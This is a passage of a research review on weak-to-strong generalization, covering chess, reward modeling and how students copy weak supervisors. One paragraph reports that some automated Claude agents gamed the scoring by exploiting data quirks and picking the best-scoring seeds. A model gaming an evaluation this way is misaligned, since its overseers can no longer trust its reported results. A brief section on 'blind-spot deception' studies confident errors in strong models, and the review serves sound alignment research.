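Filtering improved on naive finetuning for every student in the table, and four of the eight students scored higher with filtered labels than with ground truth. Greater accuracy against the answer key can't explain those four results, because about 5% of the filtered labels disagreed with it. The two sets of labels also covered different puzzles, since the trust function tended to select easier puzzles from a large pool, while the ground-truth students trained on a random sample.

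To test whether filtering helped just by selecting easier puzzles, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose weak labels at random but matched the puzzle difficulty of the filtered set. This raised the 1.7B student from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% it reached with filtering. It also helped the 4B student, but it lowered the 8B student from 33.7% to 32.7% and the 14B student from 38.1% to 35.9%. Easier puzzles therefore do not explain the benefit of filtering for larger students.

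The researchers also used Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human, to check the "wrong" moves that the trust function had kept. Stockfish often rated these moves above the ones in the answer key, and 66.1% of the "wrong" moves led to checkmate. Some puzzles have several moves that give checkmate immediately, but the dataset lists only one of them, so some apparent errors are good moves.

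These alternatives contributed only a little. When the researchers kept the same puzzles but replaced every label with the official answer, the 14B student's score fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. That was still higher than the 39.9% it reached with correct labels on random puzzles, so most of its advantage came from the choice of puzzles. But the 4B and 8B students, when trained on official answers, scored about a point lower with the filtered puzzles than with random ones.

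A PGR above 100% on chess therefore means that the student trained on a more useful set of puzzles than the ceiling model did, not that the weak supervisor's labels were better than the answer key. The ceiling model might also score higher if its training puzzles could be chosen as freely.

A simpler filter kept only the moves the supervisor rated most probable. It brought the 4B student to 36.9%, better than the trust function's 35.4%, but it brought the 14B student to 37.5%, slightly worse than no filtering.

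Uzunoğlu and colleagues then combined filtering with bootstrapping, starting from Qwen3-0.6B and using each trained student as the next supervisor.

| Student | Naive, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | Naive, chained | Filtered, directly from Qwen3-0.6B | Filtered, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 30.1 | 35.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 39.1 | 44.1 | 48.2 |

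The filtered chain took Qwen3-14B to 48.2%, compared with about 40% with ground-truth training. A single filtered step from Qwen3-8B reached 46.1%, about halfway between the direct method and the full chain. Without filtering, chaining added only one point at the largest size, much less than one might expect from the 2023 results. Direct training already gave the 14B student a PGR of 95%, which left little for smaller steps to recover. Unlike the 2023 version, the filtered chain needs ground-truth labels for its trust functions.

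### Possible reasons for the 2023 decline

Chess differs from the language tasks in having many possible wrong answers and hard labels. These can't be enough on their own to make recovery shrink with student size, because the Qwen3 students faced both and their PGR reached 95%. But both could still hold a student back. If a supervisor gives 40% to a bad move and 35% to the best one, for example, its hard label contains only the bad move, while a soft label would have shown that the best move was a close second. Nobody has compared hard and soft labels in these chess experiments.

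Another possible explanation is the mismatch between the moves people play and the best moves. The 2023 prompts looked like the game records from pretraining, so they may have encouraged students to predict what a person would play. The 2026 prompts listed the pieces and their squares instead. However, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found no measurable benefit from giving language models full game records instead of board positions when training them on Lichess puzzles. That study did not use weak labels, so it does not rule out an effect here. But the larger untrained models in 2023 found the best move more often, which is a stronger reason to doubt this explanation. Evidently, predicting human moves led to the right answer more often as models grew.

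The 2023 students may also have trained for too long. They made five passes through their weak labels, while the 2026 students made one. In experiments with small Pythia models, longer training moved students' accuracy toward their supervisor's, which might explain why some chess students fell below their untrained level. It doesn't easily explain why larger students did relatively worse, since they agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did. No one has published a chess experiment that varies only the number of passes.

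The remaining possibility is that the students lacked some of the skill before training. Weak labels can direct a student toward an ability it already has, but they are a poor way to teach it chess. Correct labels might both draw on existing ability and teach new skill. The ceiling would then include skill gained from the correct labels, and if larger models learn more from those labels, the gap between their ceilings and what weak labels can achieve would grow.

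Several results suggest that language models lack some of this skill. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that they play decently in positions similar to their likely training data. In unfamiliar positions, base models choose moves almost at random and make many more illegal ones. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to one billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with correct answers. Models that were better at predicting human games also did better on puzzles after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it could do the same for correct moves that the model had given almost no probability, though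 it sometimes made wrong moves more likely too.

Weak labels would have trouble producing that change on hard puzzles, because the supervisor is usually wrong on them and the student is unlikely to find the right move by itself. The 2023 easy-puzzle test also fits this explanation, since correct labels on easy puzzles did not improve play on hard ones. Older evidence suggests that larger models learn more chess from good data. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) found that, in models trained specifically on chess, puzzle accuracy generally rose with both model size and the amount of training data.

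Missing skill can't explain why some students did worse than they had without training, because those students already had skill that weak supervision failed to preserve. But it does fit the difference between the two open model families. The ceiling rose by 15 points from OLMo2-1B to OLMo2-7B, while naive finetuning gained only 2. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B, the ceiling rose by less than 4 points, while naive finetuning gained 11. Correct labels made a large difference to the bigger OLMo2 models and very little to Qwen3-14B, so weak labels left much more of the gap open in OLMo2 than in Qwen3.

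## Reward modeling, where recovery stayed low

Students in the 2023 study usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, and larger students did no better than smaller ones. Experiments in 2026 reached much higher PGR on public preference data, sometimes with naive finetuning alone, but results vary a lot between models and datasets.

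### How a reward model compares two responses

A reward model reads a conversation and one possible response and outputs a number, the response's score. To compare two responses, developers run the model once on each and turn the difference between the scores, r₁ and r₂, into a probability that people prefer the second response:

σ(r₂ − r₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.5 and 1.5 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 100.5 and 101.5. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

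Burns and colleagues made their reward models by replacing a language model's last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number. The supervisor's weak labels were the probabilities from this formula, and the student trained on them for one pass without early stopping. The ground truth was the response that a human labeler picked.

Reward modeling is the closest of the study's three tasks to how developers train assistants. In RLHF, developers train the assistant to produce responses that a reward model scores highly, so the reward model's mistakes can carry over into the assistant's behavior.

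Burns and colleagues (2023) measured only the reward model's accuracy and left out the reinforcement learning step. That step could expose weaknesses that an accuracy test misses, because training for a high score favors any kind of response that the reward model overrates, including kinds that are rare in the test data. They listed this as a question for later work.

### Recovery in 2023

PGR was usually around 10% and almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student had only a little more pretraining compute than its supervisor. It stayed roughly constant as students grew. If a supervisor scored 65% and the ceiling was 75%, a typical student would score about 66%.

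Training for too long explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often peaked well before the end of the single training pass. Stopping at the peak would have added about five points of PGR, but this isn't a usable method because finding the peak requires ground-truth labels.

### Generative finetuning

Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the student on the text of chatbot responses before it saw any weak labels. They suspected that the concept of a good response was not salient enough in the base model. Earlier research had found that a language model trained to predict the text of online reviews develops a clear internal representation of sentiment without any sentiment labels. Training on chatbot responses might similarly make their quality more salient.

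The procedure, which they call generative finetuning, has two steps:

1. The student trains to predict the text of the responses in the comparison data, given the conversations. It sees preferred and rejected responses alike, with nothing to show which is which.
2. The student then trains on the weak preference labels as before.

Generative finetuning also helps a model later trained on ground truth, so the researchers gave the ceiling model the same finetuning. Suppose the supervisor scores 65%, and generative finetuning raises the student from 66% to 68% and the ceiling from 75% to 77%. PGR would rise from 10% to 30% against the old ceiling, but only to 25% against the new one, which is the fairer figure.

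With this adjustment, generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points. PGR also improved when the supervisor got the extra finetuning step. Combining generative finetuning with stopping at the best point in training brought PGR to about 30–40%, comparable to the results on language tasks and chess, but choosing that point still requires ground truth.

Generative finetuning may also have had an advantage that it would lack with superhuman models. People or stronger models wrote some of the responses, so the student could learn from text better than its own. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting responses only from weaker models to remove this advantage, but left that to future work.

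### Naive finetuning on public preference data

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, repeated the basic experiment on six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They paired a Llama supervisor with one billion parameters with a Llama student with eight billion, and a 1.7-billion Qwen3 supervisor with an eight-billion Qwen3 student. The table shows accuracy in percent for the supervisor, the naive student and the ceiling, averaged over three training runs.

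| Dataset | Llama: supervisor / student / ceiling | Llama PGR | Qwen3: supervisor / student / ceiling | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.0 / 75.7 / 79.3 | 32% | 75.7 / 72.7 / 79.2 | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.5 / 72.6 / 72.6 | 99% | 71.1 / 71.5 / 71.3 | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.9 / 76.7 / 77.3 | 73% | 77.0 / 76.6 / 77.4 | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.0 / 73.1 / 72.5 | 123% | 71.8 / 73.3 / 72.7 | 161% |
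| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9 / 90.8 / 89.3 | 146% | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.1 | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | 89.2 / 90.2 / 91.1 | 56% | 89.3 / 88.8 / 92.0 | −19% |

Many of these PGR figures mean little because the gap between supervisor and ceiling is tiny. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen3 ceiling was only 0.08 points above the supervisor, while the standard deviation between runs was about half a point. Averaging the accuracies before calculating PGR gives a steadier figure. By that method, the Llama student recovered 84% of an average gap of 3.1 points, and the Qwen3 student ended slightly below its supervisor, with a PGR of −16% (both PGRs were calculated for this report).

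The Qwen3 student did worse than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and RAIL, the two datasets where the Qwen3 gap exceeded two points, so small gaps alone don't explain the Qwen3 result. Student size cannot explain the difference between the families, since both students had eight billion parameters. Le and colleagues used only one student size per family, so they did not test whether larger students recover more.

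The Llama student did far better than the 2023 results suggest, possibly because it was a chat model and had already learned a good deal about how to respond to people, while OpenAI's students were base models. But the Qwen3 student was also a chat model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Le and colleagues also tested each reward model on datasets it had not trained on. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic's helpfulness data, barely above its supervisor's 53.0%, while a student trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels scored 61.0%. PGR was therefore about 18% on Anthropic's data (calculated here), compared with 32% on HelpSteer3.

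To reduce such losses, Le and colleagues developed representation anchoring. They keep an untouched copy of the student and, during training on weak labels, penalize the student when its hidden states for the response tokens move away from the copy's. The student can still learn the task, but the penalty discourages drastic changes to what it knew before. On their own dataset, naive students had scored one point below the ceiling on average, and anchoring closed that gap. On unfamiliar datasets, it cut the loss attributable to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23.

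A strong penalty worked worse than a weak one, apparently because it kept the student from adapting to the task. Even with anchoring, the Qwen3 student trained on HelpSteer3 still performed worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

### Making more of weak preference labels

Developers can also train an assistant on preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant to make preferred responses more likely, relative to rejected ones, than they were before this training.

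*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) used DPO to compare weak labels with human ones. A small model, with 125 million or half a billion parameters, trained on 30% of the human comparisons and labeled the rest. A larger model of up to seven billion parameters then trained either on these weak labels or on the human labels for the same pairs. The weak labels worked better on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on its harmlessness and helpfulness data combined. Keeping only the 30% of weak labels with the highest confidence worked better still.

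Afzali and colleagues propose keeping all the labels and weighting each one by the small model's confidence. If the small model gives its chosen response a probability p of being preferred, the weight is 2(p − 0.5). A label with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with p = 0.55 gets 0.1. With this weighting, human labels for just 20% of the data gave better results than ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it.

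These results are not directly comparable to PGR on reward modeling. Afzali and colleagues measured improvement in the assistant's responses with a separate, pretrained reward model, rather than testing agreement with human choices, and they ran each experiment once. An assistant trained on a weak model's labels can score higher than one trained on human labels if the reward model's scores conflict with some of the human labels.

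*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes a way to get better training examples from the weak model. The method compares the weak model before and after preference training, and generates responses by favoring what that training made more likely. It then trains a larger model, first to produce these responses and then, using DPO, to prefer them over alternatives.

In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) trained a different kind of reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning. The questions were about biology, such as whether suppressing one gene affects another. Checking every step would take experts too long, so the team collected labels from several automatic sources. Some came from language models acting as judges. Others came from having a model continue the reasoning from a given step many times and counting how often it reached the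 right final answer.

Chan and colleagues estimate how much to trust each label by checking whether the sources agree about that step and about similar steps. Selecting training data this way gave competitive results with fewer labeled steps. However, both the judges and the continuation test used the correct final answers, which people would not have for questions beyond their ability.

### Nine AI agents work on the problem

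In the automated study by Wen and colleagues, published in April 2026, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on comparisons from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the tests included two further datasets, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The four approaches that two researchers first tuned by hand were:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on confident weak labels
- drawing out the student's own judgments without labels
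- training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor

The best of these reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each could run experiments in its own isolated workspace, read and post findings on a shared forum, and submit predictions for scoring. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction but no fixed procedure. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Without assigned directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

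One of the most successful methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies heavily on the student's own sense of which response is better. It works like this:

1. The student reads each pair of responses in both orders. A small probe, trained without any labels, looks for a pattern in the student's hidden states that consistently separates one response from the other.
2. The probe can't tell which side of the pattern means "better", so the method picks the side that matches the majority of the weak labels.
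3. The student trains for one pass on the weak labels. Pairs on which the probe and the supervisor agree appear more often in the training data, and pairs on which they disagree appear less often.
4. The method then tries small random changes to the student's added weights. It favors changes that make the student's answers more confident and more consistent when the two responses swap places. This step uses no labels at all.
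5. The whole process runs with 16 different random seeds, and the final prediction averages the results after removing outliers.

A much simpler method reached 0.68. The student trains for two passes on the most confident half of the weak labels, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate. It therefore learns from the reliable labels first, and the unreliable ones can change it only gradually. The result is surprising because the researchers' hand-tuned approaches also included training on confident labels.

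Part of the improvement may come from the agents effectively choosing methods on the test set, since they could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time. If a hundred equally good methods each had a measurement error of 0.05, the best-looking one would seem about 0.125 better than it really was. That is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

Some agents also gamed the scoring, for example by exploiting accidental patterns in the data or by repeatedly picking the random seed that scored best. The team disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was extremely strict.

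A fairer test is to try the methods on data that the agents did not optimize for. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the best hand-tuned result. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the student's judgment before training, which was much weaker for code.

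The team also tried one method, which had reached 0.78 in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data on which responses people find helpful. The method asks the untrained student which response is better, using several differently worded prompts, and estimates how reliable each weak label is. It then combines the two into a corrected label. On the production data, accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers only asked it for a one-token answer without reasoning.

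Anthropic has since reported better transfer in a similar study of other problems. Automated researchers looked for ways to fix ten alignment failures, and their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had worked with.

### Possible reasons for low recovery

Burns and colleagues did not know why students did so much worse on reward modeling than on the language tasks.

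An obvious suspect is that human preferences are noisy. People disagree about which response is better, and the same person may choose differently on another day. But random noise in the test labels does not by itself lower PGR. If a fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

Suppose that the supervisor, student and ceiling model have true accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, and that a fifth of the test labels are wrong. Their measured accuracies will be 62%, 68% and 74%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks from 20 points to 12, but the student still recovers half of it. Noise in the test labels therefore makes PGR harder to measure accurately but doesn't bias it. Noise in the training data is more complicated, because it can harm the supervisor and the ceiling model by different amounts.

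Consistent habits among the labelers could lower PGR. If labelers tend to favor long answers, for instance, the ceiling model can learn this from their choices. A student that judges helpfulness well in general, but learns the labelers' habits only from a small model's imperfect labels, will score below the ceiling model.

The results of Le and colleagues suggest that reward models learn a lot that is specific to one dataset. The Llama student scored 61.0% on Anthropic's helpfulness data when trained on HelpSteer3's correct labels, and 72.6% when trained on the correct labels from Anthropic's data. Across all the combinations, training on another dataset's correct labels lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points. The datasets differ in their conversations and response styles as well as in their labelers, so labelers' habits may account for only part of the drop. Nobody has tested this explanation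 on OpenAI's data, which is not public.

There is better evidence that the concept of a good response is not salient enough in the student. Generative finetuning tests this fairly directly because it adds no information about preferences, and it still raises PGR. The anchoring results also fit, because keeping the student close to its pretrained state helps it learn more from weak labels. The failure on Claude Sonnet 4 fits too, since the untrained model's preferences were faint and the method gained almost nothing. Yao and colleagues found that a student of fixed size beats its supervisor on preference data only after enough pretraining.

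A small reward model may also make mistakes that are especially easy to learn, such as always favoring longer or more polite answers. In the 2023 experiments, stopping training at the best possible point recovered only about five points, so errors that the student picks up late in training explain only a small part of the shortfall, and errors that it learns from the start could explain more. Burns and colleagues compared different kinds of labeling errors only on language tasks, so they did not test this on preferences.

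A student can make mistakes that don't come from its supervisor. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a strong model is confidently wrong about a preference while its weak supervisor is close to undecided. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure detects only confident errors, not intent to deceive. In four training setups on two preference datasets, these errors were most closely associated with high variance in the strong model's confidence scores. Because the supervisor was close to undecided in these cases, the student could not have copied its confidence from the corresponding label.

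### Should a student override preferences?

One reader of the 2023 study questioned whether high PGR is the right goal for reward modeling. A science question has a correct answer that the supervisor may get wrong, so a student can improve on the supervisor by departing from its labels. But if the labels express what people want, an AI that faithfully learns them seems to be doing its job, and replacing them with its own idea of what people should want sounds more like a failure of alignment than a success.

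In the experiment, the weak labels were a small model's guesses about what people would choose, and the ground truth was what people had actually chosen, so the student was not overriding anyone's preferences when it disagreed with the labels. A student with high PGR was closer to human preferences than its labels were. The objection applies to the future situation the experiment represents, in which people take the small model's place and no better record of their preferences exists.

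Burns and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where people cannot judge the responses. Someone may know that they want safe code that follows their instructions but be unable to tell which of two enormous programs meets that description, so their choice between the programs is a poor guide to what they want. The researchers hope to draw out what a strong model knows about such questions, including whether a statement is true or a program is secure. They explicitly assume that this can be useful without first settling what human values are.

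The reader had anticipated this reply, and argued that nobody should train an AI on such choices. If people are choosing almost at random between things they don't understand, it would be better to train the AI to follow instructions on tasks they can judge, and then tell it what they want. This avoids bad labels, but the AI must still generalize from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. In the 2023 chess experiments, correct labels on easy puzzles did not improve play on hard ones. Instruction following might generalize better, since an AI that can already do the harder tasks would only need to apply its abilities to what people ask for.

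In the reward-modeling experiment, a small model can mispredict a human choice because it doesn't understand the responses or because it has the wrong idea of what people value. PGR counts both as errors for the student to correct. If people were the supervisors, a strong student should correct their misunderstandings of a response but not their values, and a single score for agreement with ground truth cannot show whether it has learned this difference.

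## How often larger students repeat their supervisor's mistakes

Students of every size repeated some of their supervisor's mistakes, but larger students repeated fewer than smaller ones did. PGR doesn't measure how many of a student's remaining mistakes came from the weak labels. To look for copying, Burns and colleagues checked whether the student's true accuracy fell during training as the student fitted the weak labels more closely. They also measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which the two models give the same answer, separately for examples the supervisor got right and examples it got wrong.

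### Accuracy during training

In reward modeling, students only slightly larger than their supervisor usually improved throughout training, while much larger students often peaked well before finishing their single pass through the data.

The students probably overfit to the weak labels, meaning that they learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and then made the same kinds of mistakes on new examples. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes particular training examples, usually after seeing them several times. That is unlikely here because the students had seen each example at most once.

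Stopping training when the student was most accurate would have added about 15 points of PGR on language tasks and about 5 on reward modeling. On language tasks, it would also have given about 10 points more than stopping when the student agreed most with held-out weak labels. Noisy accuracy measurements may make these figures slightly too high.

Using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop training captured only about a third of the possible benefit on language tasks. These labels come from the same supervisor as the training labels, so they contain the same kinds of mistakes. A student that starts to reproduce those mistakes will seem to be improving on both sets.

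Burns and colleagues also tried standard ways to limit overfitting, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a stronger penalty on large weights. Neither helped significantly.

Training on more data can also lead a student to copy its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) describes language models trained on a teacher's text predictions, using 8 billion to 512 billion tokens. Students larger than their teacher beat it only when the data was limited. With enough tokens, their loss rose again until it matched the teacher's, as expected if a student with unlimited data becomes a perfect copy. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that extra weak labels can also erase a student's advantage in linear regression, even when every student trains to completion.

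*From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) found a similar rise and fall in small artificial experiments. The student beat its weak supervisor early in training, then often declined to about the supervisor's accuracy or below it.

### Counting repeated mistakes

Suppose a supervisor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right. The table shows two possible students.

| | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|
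| Agrees with the supervisor's 60 right answers | 54 | 55 |
| Agrees with the supervisor's 40 wrong answers | 24 | 12 |
| Corrects the supervisor's wrong answers | 16 | 28 |
| Accuracy | 54 + 16 = 70% | 55 + 28 = 83% |
| Agreement | 54 + 24 = 78% | 55 + 12 = 67% |

Both students are more accurate than their supervisor. Student A still agrees with its supervisor more often than with the correct answers, while student B fits the correct answers better than it fits the kind of labels it was trained on.

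In general, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the share of its right answers that the student agrees with, and e the share of its wrong answers that the student repeats. On a yes-or-no task,

accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − e)

agreement = ac + (1 − a)e.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

accuracy − agreement = (1 − a)(1 − 2e).

A student's accuracy is therefore higher than its agreement with its supervisor exactly when it repeats fewer than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Student A repeats 60% of them and student B repeats 30%, so only B meets this condition. Burns and colleagues saw agreement drop below accuracy in a few of the cases where their confidence loss worked best.

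Agreement with the supervisor also limits how much a student can improve on it. Each time a student disagrees on a yes-or-no question, it either corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Student A disagrees on 22 questions, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 6, for a net gain of 10. A student that agrees with its supervisor 95% of the time can be at most five percentage points more accurate. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for models that output probabilities. Training on weak labels tightens this limit because it pushes the student's predictions toward the supervisor's.

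With naive finetuning, students of every size agreed with their supervisors at high rates on all three of OpenAI's tasks, and agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When it is higher, the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 60 questions and a student agrees with it on 78, at least 18 of those agreements are on wrong answers.

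High agreement alone doesn't prove that one model learned from the other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) points out that a model with 75% accuracy and one with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of examples, even if they trained independently.

One way to adjust for this is to compare the observed agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If s is the student's accuracy, their expected agreement on yes-or-no questions is

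as + (1 − a)(1 − s).

The adjusted score is the observed agreement minus this expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. It is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always agree. Student A scores 0.52 and student B scores 0.24, so student B's mistakes resemble the supervisor's less even after adjusting for its higher accuracy. Goel and colleagues use an extension of this score that also accounts for the models' probabilities.

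### The effect of student size

On the language tasks, larger students agreed less with a given supervisor. The trend was especially strong on examples the supervisor got wrong, and it also appeared when Burns and colleagues compared the models' probabilities instead of their final answers. Results on reward modeling were similar, and overall agreement also fell on chess.

This surprised the researchers. Training rewarded every student for matching the supervisor, and larger students had more capacity to do so. Mathematical work on simpler models might also suggest the opposite trend. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes that work as showing that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A student that can represent more might therefore inherit more.

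Early stopping does not seem to explain the result. Burns and colleagues write in their main text that they trained the students without it, although their appendix describes early stopping in the language experiments. The method described there kept the version of each student that agreed most with the supervisor, so it should have favored copying. Agreement also fell with size among the chess and reward-modeling students, which were trained without early stopping.

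On a yes-or-no task, a student that misses a question the supervisor also missed has always repeated the supervisor's answer. The finding that larger students repeated fewer mistakes therefore means that they were more accurate on the questions the supervisor missed. They may have been more accurate on those questions whatever labels they were trained on, so it is less clear that they were better at resisting bad labels.

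For example, suppose the supervisor gets 40 questions wrong. Without weak labels, a small model would miss 20 of those questions and a large model would miss 8. If weak labels cause four additional mistakes in each, the small student repeats 24 of the supervisor's mistakes and the large one repeats 12. The large student repeats half as many, even though the labels harmed both students equally.

A better test would compare each student with the same model trained some other way. Goel and colleagues come close to this. Their students scored 71.9% on questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so they repeated about 28% of those mistakes. The large model could have answered these questions, since the ceiling model did, so the weak labels are a more likely cause of the failures. Some of the 28% may still come from random differences between training runs. The students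 also trained with OpenAI's confidence loss, so naive students might repeat more mistakes. Goel and colleagues report an average over all their models, so this result doesn't show whether copying falls with student size.

For a different control, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student on another teacher, then checked how often it agreed with the first student's teacher. In many cases, it agreed nearly as often as the first student did. Much of a student's agreement with its teacher can therefore come from answers any competent model would give. The agreement plots from the 2023 weak-to-strong study have no such control.

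Less copying also did not raise PGR on reward modeling, where PGR stayed about the same as students grew. One reason is that larger students have higher ceilings, so the same gain in accuracy recovers a smaller share of the gap. Another is that a student's new errors can offset most of its corrections. If a supervisor scores 65%, and a student scores 66% while agreeing with it on 90% of comparisons, the student has corrected the supervisor on 5.5% of comparisons and got wrong another 4.5% that the supervisor got right.

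Agreement on errors is also harder to interpret when the labels are human preferences. If a person picked the worse response by accident, a supervisor that prefers the better one is counted as wrong. A student that agrees with the supervisor then seems to have copied a mistake, even though both models preferred the better response.

### When rejecting a wrong answer isn't enough

A student that rejects a wrong answer on a yes-or-no question must choose the right one. In chess, it can replace one bad move with another. The accuracy formula therefore needs another term, h, for the share of rejected wrong answers that the student replaces with the right one:

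accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − e)h.

On yes-or-no tasks, a student that is wrong where its supervisor is wrong must give the same wrong answer, so h is always 1. In chess, the student can choose a different wrong move, so h can be much lower. A chess student can therefore copy far fewer of its supervisor's mistakes yet barely improve.

Copying and PGR can both fall, as in the made-up example below. A supervisor solves 30 of 100 puzzles, and students of two sizes train on its labels.

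| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the supervisor's 30 right moves | 26 | 24 |
| Repeats the supervisor's 70 wrong moves | 40 | 25 |
| Replaces a wrong move with the right one | 8 | 12 |
| Replaces a wrong move with another wrong one | 22 | 33 |
| Agreement | 66% | 49% |
| Accuracy | 34% | 36% |
| Ceiling | 45% | 65% |
| PGR | 27% | 17% |

The larger student repeats many fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, but it replaces 33 of the 45 wrong moves it rejects with other wrong moves. It gains only two points of accuracy, although its ceiling is 20 points higher.

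The real chess results follow the same general pattern. Agreement and PGR both fell as students grew. Burns and colleagues published only overall agreement for chess, so some of the fall may have come from larger students disagreeing with the supervisor's correct moves. They also didn't report how often students corrected the supervisor's wrong moves.

To test more directly whether reducing imitation helps, the team added random noise to the weak labels. Students then reproduced the supervisor's labels less well, especially early in training, but they didn't end up more accurate. Noise makes the supervisor's mistakes harder to learn, but it also makes the correct labels less reliable.

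Falling agreement with the supervisor is weak evidence that a student has learned the intended concept. The student may be unable to find the right answer, or it may have learned a different concept that overlaps with the intended one. Researchers also need to measure accuracy and, on tasks with many possible answers, check which answer the student gives when it rejects the supervisor's label.

### Why models are bad at copying each other

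Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have trouble fitting the mistakes of smaller ones, at least when finetuned on limited data. They cite earlier distillation research in which students also matched their teachers less closely than expected.

Stanton and colleagues tried to train an image classifier to copy another with the same architecture. A perfect copy was possible, since the two could have had identical weights. But the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83% after 5,000. It matched its teacher almost perfectly only when the researchers started it close to the teacher's final weights. Otherwise, training reached a different and worse solution.

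In another of their experiments, a student was more accurate than a teacher of the same size because it copied the teacher imperfectly. With more training data, the student agreed with the teacher more but became less accurate. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, also found that students could beat teachers of the same size, on both images and text. But their students trained on true labels as well as the teacher's predictions, so imperfect copying may explain only part of the improvement.

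These studies explain why a student might fail to copy its supervisor, but not why larger students would fail more often. When Stanton and colleagues increased student size, with an ensemble of networks as the teacher, agreement between student and teacher hardly changed. Their students also started from random weights, while OpenAI's were pretrained.

Larger students often copy better when the teacher is the stronger model. In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), small image classifiers matched the largest teachers least well, apparently because they lacked capacity. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models that learn to reason from a teacher's examples. A student with 1.5 billion parameters did not move meaningfully closer to its teacher, but one with 7 billion did with both types of training data tested.

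The two trends may have a common cause. A larger model is more likely to know the right answer, so it agrees more often with a good teacher and less often with a bad one. If so, the 2023 finding reflects what larger students already know more than any special difficulty in copying. Nobody has tested this directly by giving students of several sizes both good and bad teachers on the same task.

The mistakes a student makes before training can also affect which ones it picks up. *ErrOPD* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, where a student trains on its own answers. In one set of experiments, Qwen3 students that already made a particular mistake in at least 0.11% of their answers soon made it at least half as often as the teacher did. A student that started without the mistake did not pick it up. A larger student might have some protection in this kind of training if it makes fewer of the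 teacher's mistakes to begin with. Training on fixed weak labels offers less protection, because it can push a student toward a mistake it would never have made by itself.

### Measurements since 2023

Few researchers have repeated OpenAI's analysis with students of different sizes. The closest match is *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), in which the smallest GPT-2 model supervised the three larger ones. On all four datasets, larger students' predictions differed more from the supervisor's and had a lower loss on the true labels. This fits the trend OpenAI found in 2023, but the experiment trained only a small classifier on top of each student, so these students were less able to copy their supervisor than fully finetuned ones are.

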